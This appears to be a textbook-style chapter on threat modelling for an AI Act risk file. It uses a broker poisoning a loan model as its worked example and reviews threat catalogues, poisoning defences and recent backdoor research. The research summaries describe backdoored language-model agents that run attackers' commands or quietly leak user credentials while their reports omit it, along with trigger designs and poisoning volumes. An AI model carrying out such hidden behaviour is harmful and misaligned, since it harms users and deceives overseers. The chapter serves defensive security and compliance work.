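A data-flow diagram shows how information moves between the assets. In the usual notation, rectangles are outside people or systems, circles are processes, parallel lines are stores and arrows are flows. Dashed lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parties with different permissions or different reasons to be honest. The same information also fits in a table, which is easier to update:

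| Flow | What moves | Trust boundary | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker to upload store | Loan records and labels | Outside company to firm | Login; staff match records against bank statements |
| Upload store to retraining script | All accepted records | None drawn | None |
| Retraining script to model store | New parameters | None drawn | Accuracy on the test set must not fall |
| Model store to lender | Model file | Firm to lender | Lender compares the file's fingerprint |
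| Applicant to model | Declared income and loans | Public to lender | Clerk checks debts against the credit register |
| Model to applicant | Approval or refusal | Lender to public | The lender withholds the exact score |
| Lender to firm | Repayment records | Lender to firm | None |

In the second row, staff check the records before they are stored, but the retraining script uses whatever is in the store without checking it again. An employee who can write to the store directly therefore avoids any check. The firm can either draw a boundary between the store and the script and add a second check there, or limit who has write access and record that as the reason for not drawing a boundary.

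The last row shows a feedback loop. The lender gets repayment records only from people who receive loans, so if the model wrongly refuses applicants from one district, there will be no records from them to correct the error. The loop can occur without an attacker, and it makes the damage from a successful attack last longer.

For each crossing, the assessor can work through STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. The assessor checks whether someone could impersonate a legitimate party, alter the data, deny having sent it, read it, block it or gain permissions they should not have. The checklist predates modern machine learning, so it is useful for finding ordinary security threats, such as a stolen broker password, that a specialist in adversarial examples may not think of.

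### Attacker models

An attacker model records what an assumed attacker wants, knows and can do. Foundjem and colleagues define four types of attacker by the assets they can reach:

| Attacker | Access | Assets within reach | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public black-box | Query interface only | Execution surface | An applicant with the web form |
| Grey-box collaborator | Query interface and some internal knowledge | Execution surface, some data and model artefacts | A former employee |
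| White-box insider | The full code and pipeline | Everything | An engineer at the firm |
| Supply-chain attacker | Build process or dependencies | Libraries, containers, build settings | Someone who tampers with the statistics library |

These four types do not include the dishonest broker, who can write to the training data, which neither of the first two attackers can do, but knows nothing about the code and never touches a software library. If the firm copied the four types into its file, it would leave out the attacker it has most reason to worry about. It is safer to start from the data-flow table and write an attacker model for each party that can send something across a boundary.

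For the broker, the entry might read: "A broker with a valid contract wants the lender to refuse a rival's clients. The broker can supply up to 2% of the training records, sees decisions on their own clients and can keep trying for a year. The broker cannot see the parameters, change other brokers' records or reach the test set." The entry is useful because each part of it can turn out to be false. For example, if two brokers work together, they can supply up to 4% of the records, and a test at 2% no longer covers the threat.

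Foundjem and colleagues give a similarly precise description of a former contractor. This person has lost access to a text classifier but remembers roughly how it is built, knows what public text its developers first trained it on and can still use the public query interface. The description is realistic about what people still know after leaving a company. A tester can use these details to decide what to try, but could not do so from the label "grey-box attacker" alone.

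### The main catalogues

With these documents in hand, the assessor can turn to the catalogues. They differ mostly in what they were made for.

NIST's catalogue is the report NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, whose 2025 edition came out in March. It separates predictive systems, such as the loan model, from generative ones. Within each group, it classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A typical entry defines the attack, traces the research on it and discusses the known defences and their weaknesses. The 2025 edition also gives attacks identifiers that a risk file can cite. The report is the best of the catalogues for understanding an attack, but it reads like a research survey and is slow to use as a checklist.

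MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, which is organised by the stages of an attack. Its top level consists of tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage. For example, the tactic "AI Model Access" in the July 2026 version (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) covers everything from sending queries to full knowledge of the model's internals. Each tactic groups techniques and sub-techniques, the methods an attacker uses to achieve it. An entry has an identifier, a description and links to tactics, mitigations and case studies.

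Each technique also has a maturity level, defined in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" techniques have worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" ones have worked on a realistic system, for example in a red-team exercise, and "realized" ones have appeared in real attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that sorts the techniques by this level. The filter helps readers decide what to read first, but maturity describes the general evidence for a technique and not the loan system's exposure to it, so a "feasible" attack may be easy for a broker who already has upload rights.

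OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security, publishes short lists of security risks for developers. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* covers systems built on large language models. The 2025 edition starts with prompt injection and also includes supply-chain weaknesses, data and model poisoning, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more permissions than its task needs. Each entry has a description, common examples, prevention methods and attack scenarios. A separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, covers agents that plan and act with tools. It includes goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning. Both lists show what their contributors consider most urgent, but ten entries can't cover every threat.

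ENISA published a threat landscape for AI in 2020 and *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* in 2021. The threat landscape sorts threats into broad groups that include accidental damage, outages and legal problems as well as deliberate abuse. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* is narrower and more practical, because it links threats to vulnerabilities and vulnerabilities to security controls. Both came out before the current generation of language models and agents, so they contain little about prompt injection.

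None of these replaces a catalogue of ordinary attacks, such as the theft of the broker password. MITRE's ATT&CK, the older catalogue on which it modelled ATLAS, covers those attacks. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks.

### The broker's attack in each catalogue

For the threat that a broker poisons the training data, the obvious reference in ATLAS is AML.T0020, "Poison Training Data". PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, lists it under the tactics persistence and resource development, with six mitigations and the maturity level "realized".

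The definition, which MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* page reproduces, only partly fits the broker's attack. It covers attackers who modify data or labels, as the broker does, but it also describes a hidden weakness that a special input, or trigger, activates later. The broker needs no trigger because the poisoned model will refuse ordinary applicants from the district. An assessor who takes the definition literally might test for triggers and find nothing.

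MITRE lists several related attacks separately. Compromised data sources come under AML.T0010.002, and MITRE D3FEND's *Data* page gives the example of an attacker changing labels from an outside labelling service. Publishing a poisoned dataset for others to download is AML.T0019, on MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* page. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, connects attacks to defences through the digital objects they affect. It lists no such objects for these entries, so the firm has to look elsewhere for defences.

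Industry catalogues can look at the same attack from a different angle. SPARTA's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022) comes from a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and treats poisoned training data as a way to avoid detection. The attacker corrupts the data so that a model meant to spot intrusions will miss them. The table puts the different filings side by side:

| Catalogue | Where the broker's attack belongs | What the assessor might miss |
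|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Targeted poisoning of a predictive system | How the broker gets the records into the system |
| ATLAS | AML.T0020, and AML.T0010.002 for the supplier route | Poisoning that needs no trigger |
| OWASP, language models | Data and model poisoning, but the loan model is not a language model | The whole threat, if the assessor skips the list |
| OWASP, agents | No good match; memory poisoning is the closest | The whole threat |
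| ENISA | Poisoning, a form of deliberate abuse | The details of the particular data supplier |
| SPARTA | Evasion of defences | Harm to people whom the model judges |
| CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282 | Data poisoning | Little, because the definition is broad |

The last definition, from CEN-CENELEC, is broader than the AI Act's. It includes the poisoning of data that a system uses during inference or looks up in a document store, while Article 15(5) refers to the training data. If the firm later adds an assistant that looks up lending rules, a false rule in its document store would be data poisoning under the draft standard but would need a different entry under ATLAS. The file should give the catalogue and its version along with the name of the threat, because the same name can mean different things.

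### Matching entries to assets

The assessor now combines the catalogues with the inventory. Pairing every technique and sub-technique with every asset produces far too many combinations. The November 2025 version of ATLAS had 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. With 20 assets, that makes 2,800 pairs, most of them meaningless.

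Identifying threats is more manageable in two passes. In the first, the assessor takes the Act's five named threats and NIST's broad classes and marks the assets each could affect. This should produce a page or two. In the second, the assessor follows each marked threat through the data-flow table, uses ATLAS to find the steps an attacker would need, and then uses the attacker models to rule out routes that no attacker could take.

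Each threat entry should be a sentence that names an attacker, a route, an asset and an effect, for example, "A contracted broker adds invented defaults to the monthly upload, so that the next version of the model refuses creditworthy applicants from one district." The firm can design a test for that. If the entry is only "data poisoning, AML.T0020", the tester has to guess what the assessor meant.

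Some threats identified from the diagram, such as the unchecked threshold setting, will not match an entry in any catalogue. The assessor should keep these and write "no catalogue match" in the reference column. Deleting them to make the table look consistent would remove the part of the analysis most specific to the system.

### What the catalogues leave out

Foundjem and colleagues tried to measure how complete ATLAS is. They collected 93 attack scenarios: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports on AI failures) and 55 from research papers. To find the papers, they started with 14 well-known studies and used a language model to write a search query, which returned 4,820 articles. They drew a random sample of 300, and software agents running on GPT-4o extracted the attack methods, vulnerabilities and affected stages of development. They also searched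 popular machine-learning projects on GitHub for known software flaws.

Foundjem and colleagues found 26 scenarios that ATLAS did not contain, namely the 12 incidents and the attacks in the 14 starting papers. These are separate from the 26 that ATLAS supplied. The researchers describe the missing scenarios using techniques already in ATLAS, such as crafting adversarial data or evading a model, and suggest adding them as case studies. So ATLAS mostly lacked further examples of known methods. This matters less when ATLAS is used as a checklist, but an assessor who judges likelihood by the number of case studies will underestimate some attacks.

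Some of the 12 incidents are not attacks on machine-learning systems. One is the theft of $50 million from The DAO, a blockchain investment fund with a flaw in its code. In another, fraudsters used AI to clone a company director's voice. The study also labels model extraction "EXF-T1041" and calls this an ATLAS identifier, although ATLAS identifiers begin with "AML". Its counts of the GitHub projects are also inconsistent. The study is a good source of scenarios, but a provider should take identifiers from the ATLAS catalogue itself.

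Huwyler (2025) argues in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* that ATLAS concentrates on attackers and largely excludes failures such as drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. Huwyler also criticises the OWASP list for covering only language models, and ENISA's work for being descriptive and hard to put into practice. According to Huwyler, none of the three connects a technical event to what it would cost the business.

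Huwyler proposes grouping 53 specific threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and intellectual property. Each domain corresponds to one or more kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. A company would turn a threat into a concrete scenario, estimate how often it will happen and how much it will cost, and run a simulation to decide how much money to set aside.

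To test the scheme, Huwyler classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database received between 30 May and 17 November 2025. All of them fitted:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six domains together | 9 | 7% |

A perfect fit is weak evidence when the categories are this broad, and Huwyler does not report that a second person classified the same incidents. The domains also overlap. Model extraction appears under both adversarial attacks and intellectual property, and a tainted pre-trained model could go under either poisoning or supply chain. A firm that adds up expected losses across domains might therefore count the same attack twice.

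The shares also do not measure how likely each problem is for the loan model. The misuse domain includes deepfakes and disinformation, which newspapers report but which have nothing to do with credit scoring. Huwyler acknowledges that bias and drift probably look rare because companies seldom disclose them. For a lender, bias and drift may well be more common than any attack.

The criticism of ATLAS is right, and it matters under the AI Act because the provider must also cover errors and faults. It is less fair to the others, since OWASP's list includes misinformation that a model produces without any attacker, and ENISA's 2020 groups include failures and accidents. The proposal to add business loss needs more care because, as Huwyler notes, the Act judges severity by harm to society, which is different from a company's own exposure. If the firm wants to record its own losses, it should put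 them in a separate column from harm to people.

### Threats judged irrelevant

Many catalogue entries will not apply to the loan model. The firm's reason for excluding model poisoning, that it uses no pre-trained components, is enough for the threat as Article 15(5) defines it, but not for the ATLAS entry with a similar name. As MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model* page shows, AML.T0018.000 also covers an attacker who changes a model's weights directly. An engineer with access to the model store could do that to a model of any origin. A careful entry would therefore exclude only part of the threat:

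| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Model poisoning through a pre-trained component |
| Decision | Not applicable |
| Reason | The firm trains the model from scratch on loan records |
| Evidence | The bill of materials for version 14 contains no pre-trained model |
| Still open | An insider changes the parameters in the model store (separate entry) |
| Reconsider if | The firm adds a pre-trained component, such as one that reads payslips |
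| Catalogue version | ATLAS 2026.07 |
| Decided by | Head of security, 22 July 2026 |

A threat should be marked "not applicable" only if the system has nothing for the attack to act on. If the firm thinks an attack is possible but unlikely, or that the lender's measures already deal with it, the threat still needs a score and an owner. Never having seen an attack is evidence only about its likelihood, and it is weak evidence if nobody was looking for the attack.

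People most often leave out the field that records the condition for reconsidering a threat. Prompt injection does not apply to the loan model today, but it will if the firm adds a language model to summarise applicants' letters. The engineer who adds it may never have read the risk file, so it helps to copy these conditions into the checklist that engineers follow before each release.

The catalogues change as well. Foundjem and colleagues worked with a copy of ATLAS whose scenarios ran to 2024, and the totals have risen quickly since:

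| ATLAS version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy used by Foundjem and colleagues | 14 | 52 | 39 | 26 |
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. A file that covered every technique in September 2025 would have lacked 18 by November, although some of the additions describe attacks researchers already knew about. Nobody can call such a list complete, so a provider can't support the claim "all known threats considered", but an auditor can check the claim "all entries in ATLAS 2026.07 considered".

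The choice of entries also depends on who contributes. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for supporting the latest phase of ATLAS, including five banks, Microsoft and several security companies. These organisations see many attacks, so their input is useful. But the list includes no benefits office and no group representing people whom AI systems assess, so attacks that mainly hurt those people may take longer to appear in ATLAS.

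The loan firm retrains every month, so it could read the list of changes in ATLAS at the same time. It only has to check whether a new or altered entry affects one of its assets, and record the answer even if it is no. It need not repeat the whole analysis.

### Bills of materials

The inventory needs more detail on suppliers than on other assets, because a flaw in a supplier's component can suddenly put the firm at risk. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. Two common formats support AI bills of materials. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024.

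For the loan model, part of the list might look like this:

| Component | Supplier | Version | Origin and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records, June batch | 60 brokers | Date and file fingerprint | Share of records per broker; date of the bank-statement check |
| Test set | Lender | Version 3 and file fingerprint | Drawn from the lender's own loans; brokers have no access |
| Statistics library | Open-source project | Release number and file fingerprint | Known flaws checked on the day of retraining |
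| Loan model, version 14 | The firm | File fingerprint | Links to the three rows above |

The final row is the most useful after an attack. If the firm discovers in September that one broker has been inventing defaults since June, it can use the links in this row to find every model version trained on those records, rather than having to suspect every version.

Software dependencies are a good reason to automate the list. Among the GitHub projects that Foundjem and colleagues examined, 86 had reported at least one known vulnerability, and the flaws came from 227 dependencies. The machine-learning framework TensorFlow accounted for 184 occurrences in seven projects. Pillow, an image-processing library, affected eleven projects, the most of any of the ten most frequent dependencies. A firm may use such a library only because another library depends on it, and a list limited to the components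 its own engineers chose will omit it.

Annex IV of the AI Act does not explicitly require a bill of materials. The Cyber Resilience Act does require one for the software in products it covers, including at least the direct dependencies. Data has been harder to standardise. In 2023, Bezombes and colleagues found that existing standards did not seem to address the traceability and lineage of data and AI components. Providers can record this information in newer formats, but their suppliers still have to give it to them.

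According to the copy on PromptRiskDB, ATLAS lists an AI bill of materials as a mitigation for poisoned training data. However, a fingerprint in the bill proves only that a file has not changed since the firm recorded it, so it does not show whether the broker's records were already false when they arrived. In the risk file, the bill of materials therefore belongs with the measures for tracing and repairing damage, and the firm still needs the comparison with bank statements to keep invented records out.

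## Poisoned data and poisoned models

The right measures depend on what the attacker wants and how the poisoned material gets in. Matching uploads against bank statements catches a broker who invents defaults, but not one who sends only real records and leaves out everyone in the district who repaid. It also does not help a firm that downloads its model from a public website.

### What the attacker wants

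Some attackers want to make the model less accurate for everyone. A broker could do this by labelling loans "repaid" or "defaulted" at random. In language models, the damage grows roughly as a power of the share of corrupted training text, according to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026). The loan firm has a good chance of noticing such an attack because it checks every new version on a test set that brokers cannot access.

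A targeted attack, such as the one on the rival's clients, is harder to detect. Suppose 3% of applicants come from the district and the poisoned model wrongly refuses one in five of them. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.6 percentage points, which is six more errors on a test set of 1,000 loans and could easily be chance.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that applies only when a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in the input. For example, a larger loan model might also use the amount requested. A broker uploads many records in which people who asked for exactly €7,310 all repaid, and the model learns to approve requests for that amount. The broker's clients can then ask for €7,310 to get approved. Accuracy tests will probably miss the backdoor, because hardly anyone in the test set asked for that amount.

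### The 250-document experiments

Most research on backdoors now concerns language models, which first learn from huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount for a large model. In October 2025 a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the text.

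Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

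The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

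In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. The trigger made a chat model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

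The team chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it without further training, but it is a simple behaviour to learn. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the experiments do not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a behaviour as complex as stealing data.

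### Follow-up work in 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour over the whole course of training. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the models further on clean data and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. A file path containing a certain company's name triggered the backdoor, which made the agent download and run an attacker's program.

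With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, as poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% and clean ones 58.3%.

Other teams looked at fine-tuning. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained agents to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input. The numbers needed differ widely:

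| Experiment | Stage poisoned | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at all sizes |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean training | Running an attacker's command (rare-string trigger) | 2,500 | 1.4% of requests, in a single run |
| Hu and colleagues | The same | The same | 500,000 | 20.0% of requests, in a single run |
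| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Leaking credentials | Under 750 | Never took hold |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Leaking credentials | About 1,000 or more | Commonly took hold |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Fine-tuning | Changed output at a chosen input length | 90 | 91% success on average |

So 250 is not a general safety threshold. The finding that adding clean data offers little protection is better supported. In 161 runs, Pallakonda and colleagues also found that whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor usually started to activate without its trigger, which makes it easier to detect.

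It is less clear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that attacks with either trigger were more successful on larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a competitor, without a trigger. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model eleven times its size kept less than 15%. The effect of model size probably depends on the planted behaviour, so a provider should not assume that choosing a smaller or larger model is a defence.

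Nobody ran these experiments on credit models, but they suggest that the loan firm should cap the number of training records from each broker as well as the percentage. Its current limit of 2% allows a broker to supply 1,000 fakes in a set of 50,000 records, and 10,000 if the set grows to 500,000.

### How poisoned material gets in

The public web is the most open route for poisoning training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in a comment section ends up in that data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments remained after pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. Together, these rates imply that an attempt would succeed on about 0.13% of pages. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the data would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with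 automated posting. Online advertisements did not work because their content does not appear in the plain text that crawlers save.

Attackers can also poison data through the people who supply labels or ratings. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though there is less research on how practical this is. AESIA gives the example of an attendance system in which someone alters the labels on biometric data so that the system misidentifies one employee as another. User feedback carries the same risk if the developer trains on it, since anyone with an account can rate an answer as good.

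An attacker can poison a retrieval store, a collection of documents that a language model looks up while it answers, without training the model. A false lending rule, for example, takes effect as soon as someone saves it to the store. This kind of poison is the easiest to remove, because deleting the document is enough unless the system has stored answers based on it.

The publisher of a downloaded model may be the attacker. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built leaked credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in standard tests their replies never mentioned it. A buyer who compared benchmark scores and read the agent's summaries would see good work. The files around the weights need checking too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a poisoned model from ordinary malware in a model file, which runs when someone loads the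 file. Malware scanners can look for the latter. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a backdoor in the template that arranges a conversation before the model processes it. The weights were clean, so checking them alone would not have revealed the backdoor. In one demonstration, it became active when a checkout page asked for a card number and security code.

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model on their own data and send a coordinator only the changes to its parameters. A dishonest participant can send manipulated changes, which AESIA classes as model poisoning. If ten lenders trained a loan model this way to keep their customers' records private, the coordinator could not check those records against bank statements, which would otherwise be its best defence against poisoning.

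### Checking the data

Provenance records show where each batch of data came from and who has changed it. AESIA wants all data sources under version control for this reason. A digital signature proves who sent a file and that nobody has altered it since. Both are easy to use for a firm with 60 known suppliers, but text from the web usually has nobody to sign it. Both also assume that suppliers are honest and keep their signing keys safe.

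Filters and robust training methods look for the poison itself. AESIA lists several:

| Method | How it works | What it assumes | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter | Flags records far from the rest | Poisoned records look unusual | May delete real but unusual people |
| Label comparison | Compares a record's label with those of similar records | Most similar records are honest | A cluster of fakes confirms itself |
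| RONI ("reject on negative impact") | Trains with and without a batch and rejects it if accuracy falls | Poison lowers accuracy | One extra training run per batch; misses targeted attacks |
| TRIM | Fits the model repeatedly to the records with the smallest errors | A rough idea of how many records are poisoned | Ignores some valid records |
| STRIP | Disturbs an input and sees whether the answer stays suspiciously constant | The attack uses a strong trigger | Extra computation; useless if there is no trigger |

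Most of these would fail against a careful broker who invents borrowers with ordinary incomes and debts. No single record looks odd, but the default rate in one district jumps. AESIA therefore also recommends watching the distribution of each variable and the relationships between variables. It warns against deleting outliers without finding out why they are unusual. Incomes, for example, are not normally distributed, so a simple filter would remove high earners. The firm can adapt RONI by comparing refusals by district instead of overall accuracy. That takes 60 extra training runs a month, which is easy for a model with three parameters but infeasible for a large language model.

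Filtering pretraining text is even harder. Hu and colleagues got their best results with documents that stated the hidden rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix. They argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all of these documents because an attacker may need so few.

### Scanning a finished model

A provider that downloads a model cannot check its training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a programme on this problem run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. One approach looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast but works best on small models when there are clean models to compare them with. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor.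 It was arguably the most successful method in the programme, but it needs far more computing power.

Detectors built for images often failed on text, and Reese and colleagues regard detection in large language models as unsolved. They also found that clean models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, for instance by associating cows with grass. A trigger found by a scanner is therefore a defect to record, but it does not prove that anyone attacked the model.

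Microsoft's scanner, from February 2026, checks language models with downloadable weights for poisoning. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning data, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of this data, then tests which fragments change its behaviour in ways typical of poisoned models. Microsoft tried it on models of up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft recommends it only as one part of a wider defence.

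A trigger can also be a theme instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the sampling idea on a model whose backdoor reacted to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to that theme. When the file records a clean scan, it should therefore also state which kinds of trigger the scanner can find.

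If the system takes actions, the provider can check those instead. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each command before it runs. It caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the malicious commands were the same command in different conversations, so the test is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch other attacks. The monitor also sent 42.9% of commands to a second, slower model, which raised the average delay to about half a second per command.

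### A defence with a proof

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a method that comes with a guarantee, unlike those described so far. The provider divides the training records into separate groups, trains one model on each group and combines the models' outputs by vote. A fixed formula assigns each record to a group based on its content, so adding or deleting one record changes only one group and therefore at most one vote.

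Suppose the firm trains 90 loan models, and for one applicant 70 vote to approve and 20 to refuse. Each poisoned record can at best turn one approval into a refusal. After r poisoned records, the worst possible result is

70 − r approvals against 20 + r refusals

Approval keeps its majority as long as 70 − r > 20 + r, which means r < 25. At r = 25 the vote is tied at 45 each. If ties count as approval, the attacker needs at least 26 records to change the answer. If ties count as refusal, 25 might be enough, so the guarantee covers only 24. The firm has to fix the tie rule in advance and write it down.

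These figures are for records added or deleted. Altering a record counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one group and may put the new one in another. A guarantee of 24 therefore covers 12 altered records. The same data must also produce the same model every time, or a vote could change even when the data had not.

The price is accuracy, since each model sees only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi report these results for image recognition:

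| Images | Training images | Models voting | Accuracy without an attack | Additions or deletions that at least half of test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
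| Small photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

Adding models does not always increase protection, because models trained on too little data make more mistakes and disagree more, which narrows the voting margin. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger guarantees by using each record to train several models. Further gains may be small. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), this kind of voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

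The loan model suits this method because it can learn three parameters from a few hundred records. But a guarantee that covers 24 records does not protect against a broker who can upload 1,000. The firm could instead send all of a broker's records to the same model. With 60 brokers and 30 models, a vote of 22 to 8 would then withstand six dishonest brokers under either tie rule, however many records they upload. This assumes that nobody can upload under another broker's name. Accuracy may also suffer if a broker works in only one district, because that broker's model will have little training data from other districts.

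The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. It applies to one decision at a time and ensures only that poisoning will not change the answer, so if the clean models would have refused a creditworthy applicant, the poisoned ones will too.

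### Going back to a clean version

When a firm finds that a model has been poisoned, replacing it is safer than trying to repair it with extra training, because Reese and colleagues found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. The firm can do this only if it has kept earlier versions and their data, and knows when the poisoning began.

Once the bill of materials shows which model versions used the dishonest broker's records, the lender can return to the last version that did not. That version may be some months out of date, but the lender can use it the same day while the developers prepare and test a clean replacement. The lender should monitor the affected district for longer than usual because of the feedback loop in the repayment records.

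Removing the effects of poisoning from a large language model may require repeating its pretraining, which few providers can afford. A provider that fine-tuned a downloaded model can fine-tune the original download again, but this helps only if that download was clean. Providers should ideally choose a replacement model from a different publisher in advance.

### What to record

The following entry uses invented results for the loan model:

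| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data sources | 60 brokers under contract; the lender's repayment records; no public data or pre-trained components |
| Poisoning assumed | One broker, up to 2% of the data (1,000 of 50,000 records); two brokers together, 4% |
| Test | Developers add invented defaults from one district to a copy of the data, retrain and count wrongful refusals there; ten runs each at 1%, 2% and 4% |
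| Threshold, set beforehand | Wrongful refusals in the district rise by no more than 2 percentage points in any run |
| Results | Largest rise 0.4 points at 1%, 1.5 points at 2% and 5.1 points at 4%; the last fails |
| Action | Brokers with the same owner share one 2% limit; secret cooperation stays in the risk register |
| Not tested | Brokers who leave out real repayments |
| Roll-back plan | Keep the last 12 versions and their data; head of security decides; lender switches within one working day; last rehearsed in May |

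The developers use ten runs because a single run can mislead. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' set-ups, four runs differed only in their random starting point, yet the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The developers should also invent new fakes for each run, since a real broker will not use the developers' own.

AESIA also wants the user manual to list each weakness in the training data with the control that addresses it. If the lender does the final training on its own customers' data, the manual must explain how to apply those controls, and the lender must carry out the same data security measures as the provider.

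## Adversarial inputs, overload attacks and model flaws

Applicants may be able to fool a model even if the firm trained it on clean data. Poisoning requires access to the training data or the weights, but attacking a finished model often requires only sending it an input, which anyone who applies can do in the loan case.

### How adversarial examples work

The refused applicant with €3,000 a month and two loans has z = 1. Approval requires a score above 0.8, so z must exceed 1.386. Since w₁ is 1 per €1,000 of monthly income, overstating that income by €387 is enough. The lie has to be fairly large because the model has only two inputs, but an attacker can spread the change across thousands of pixels in an image.

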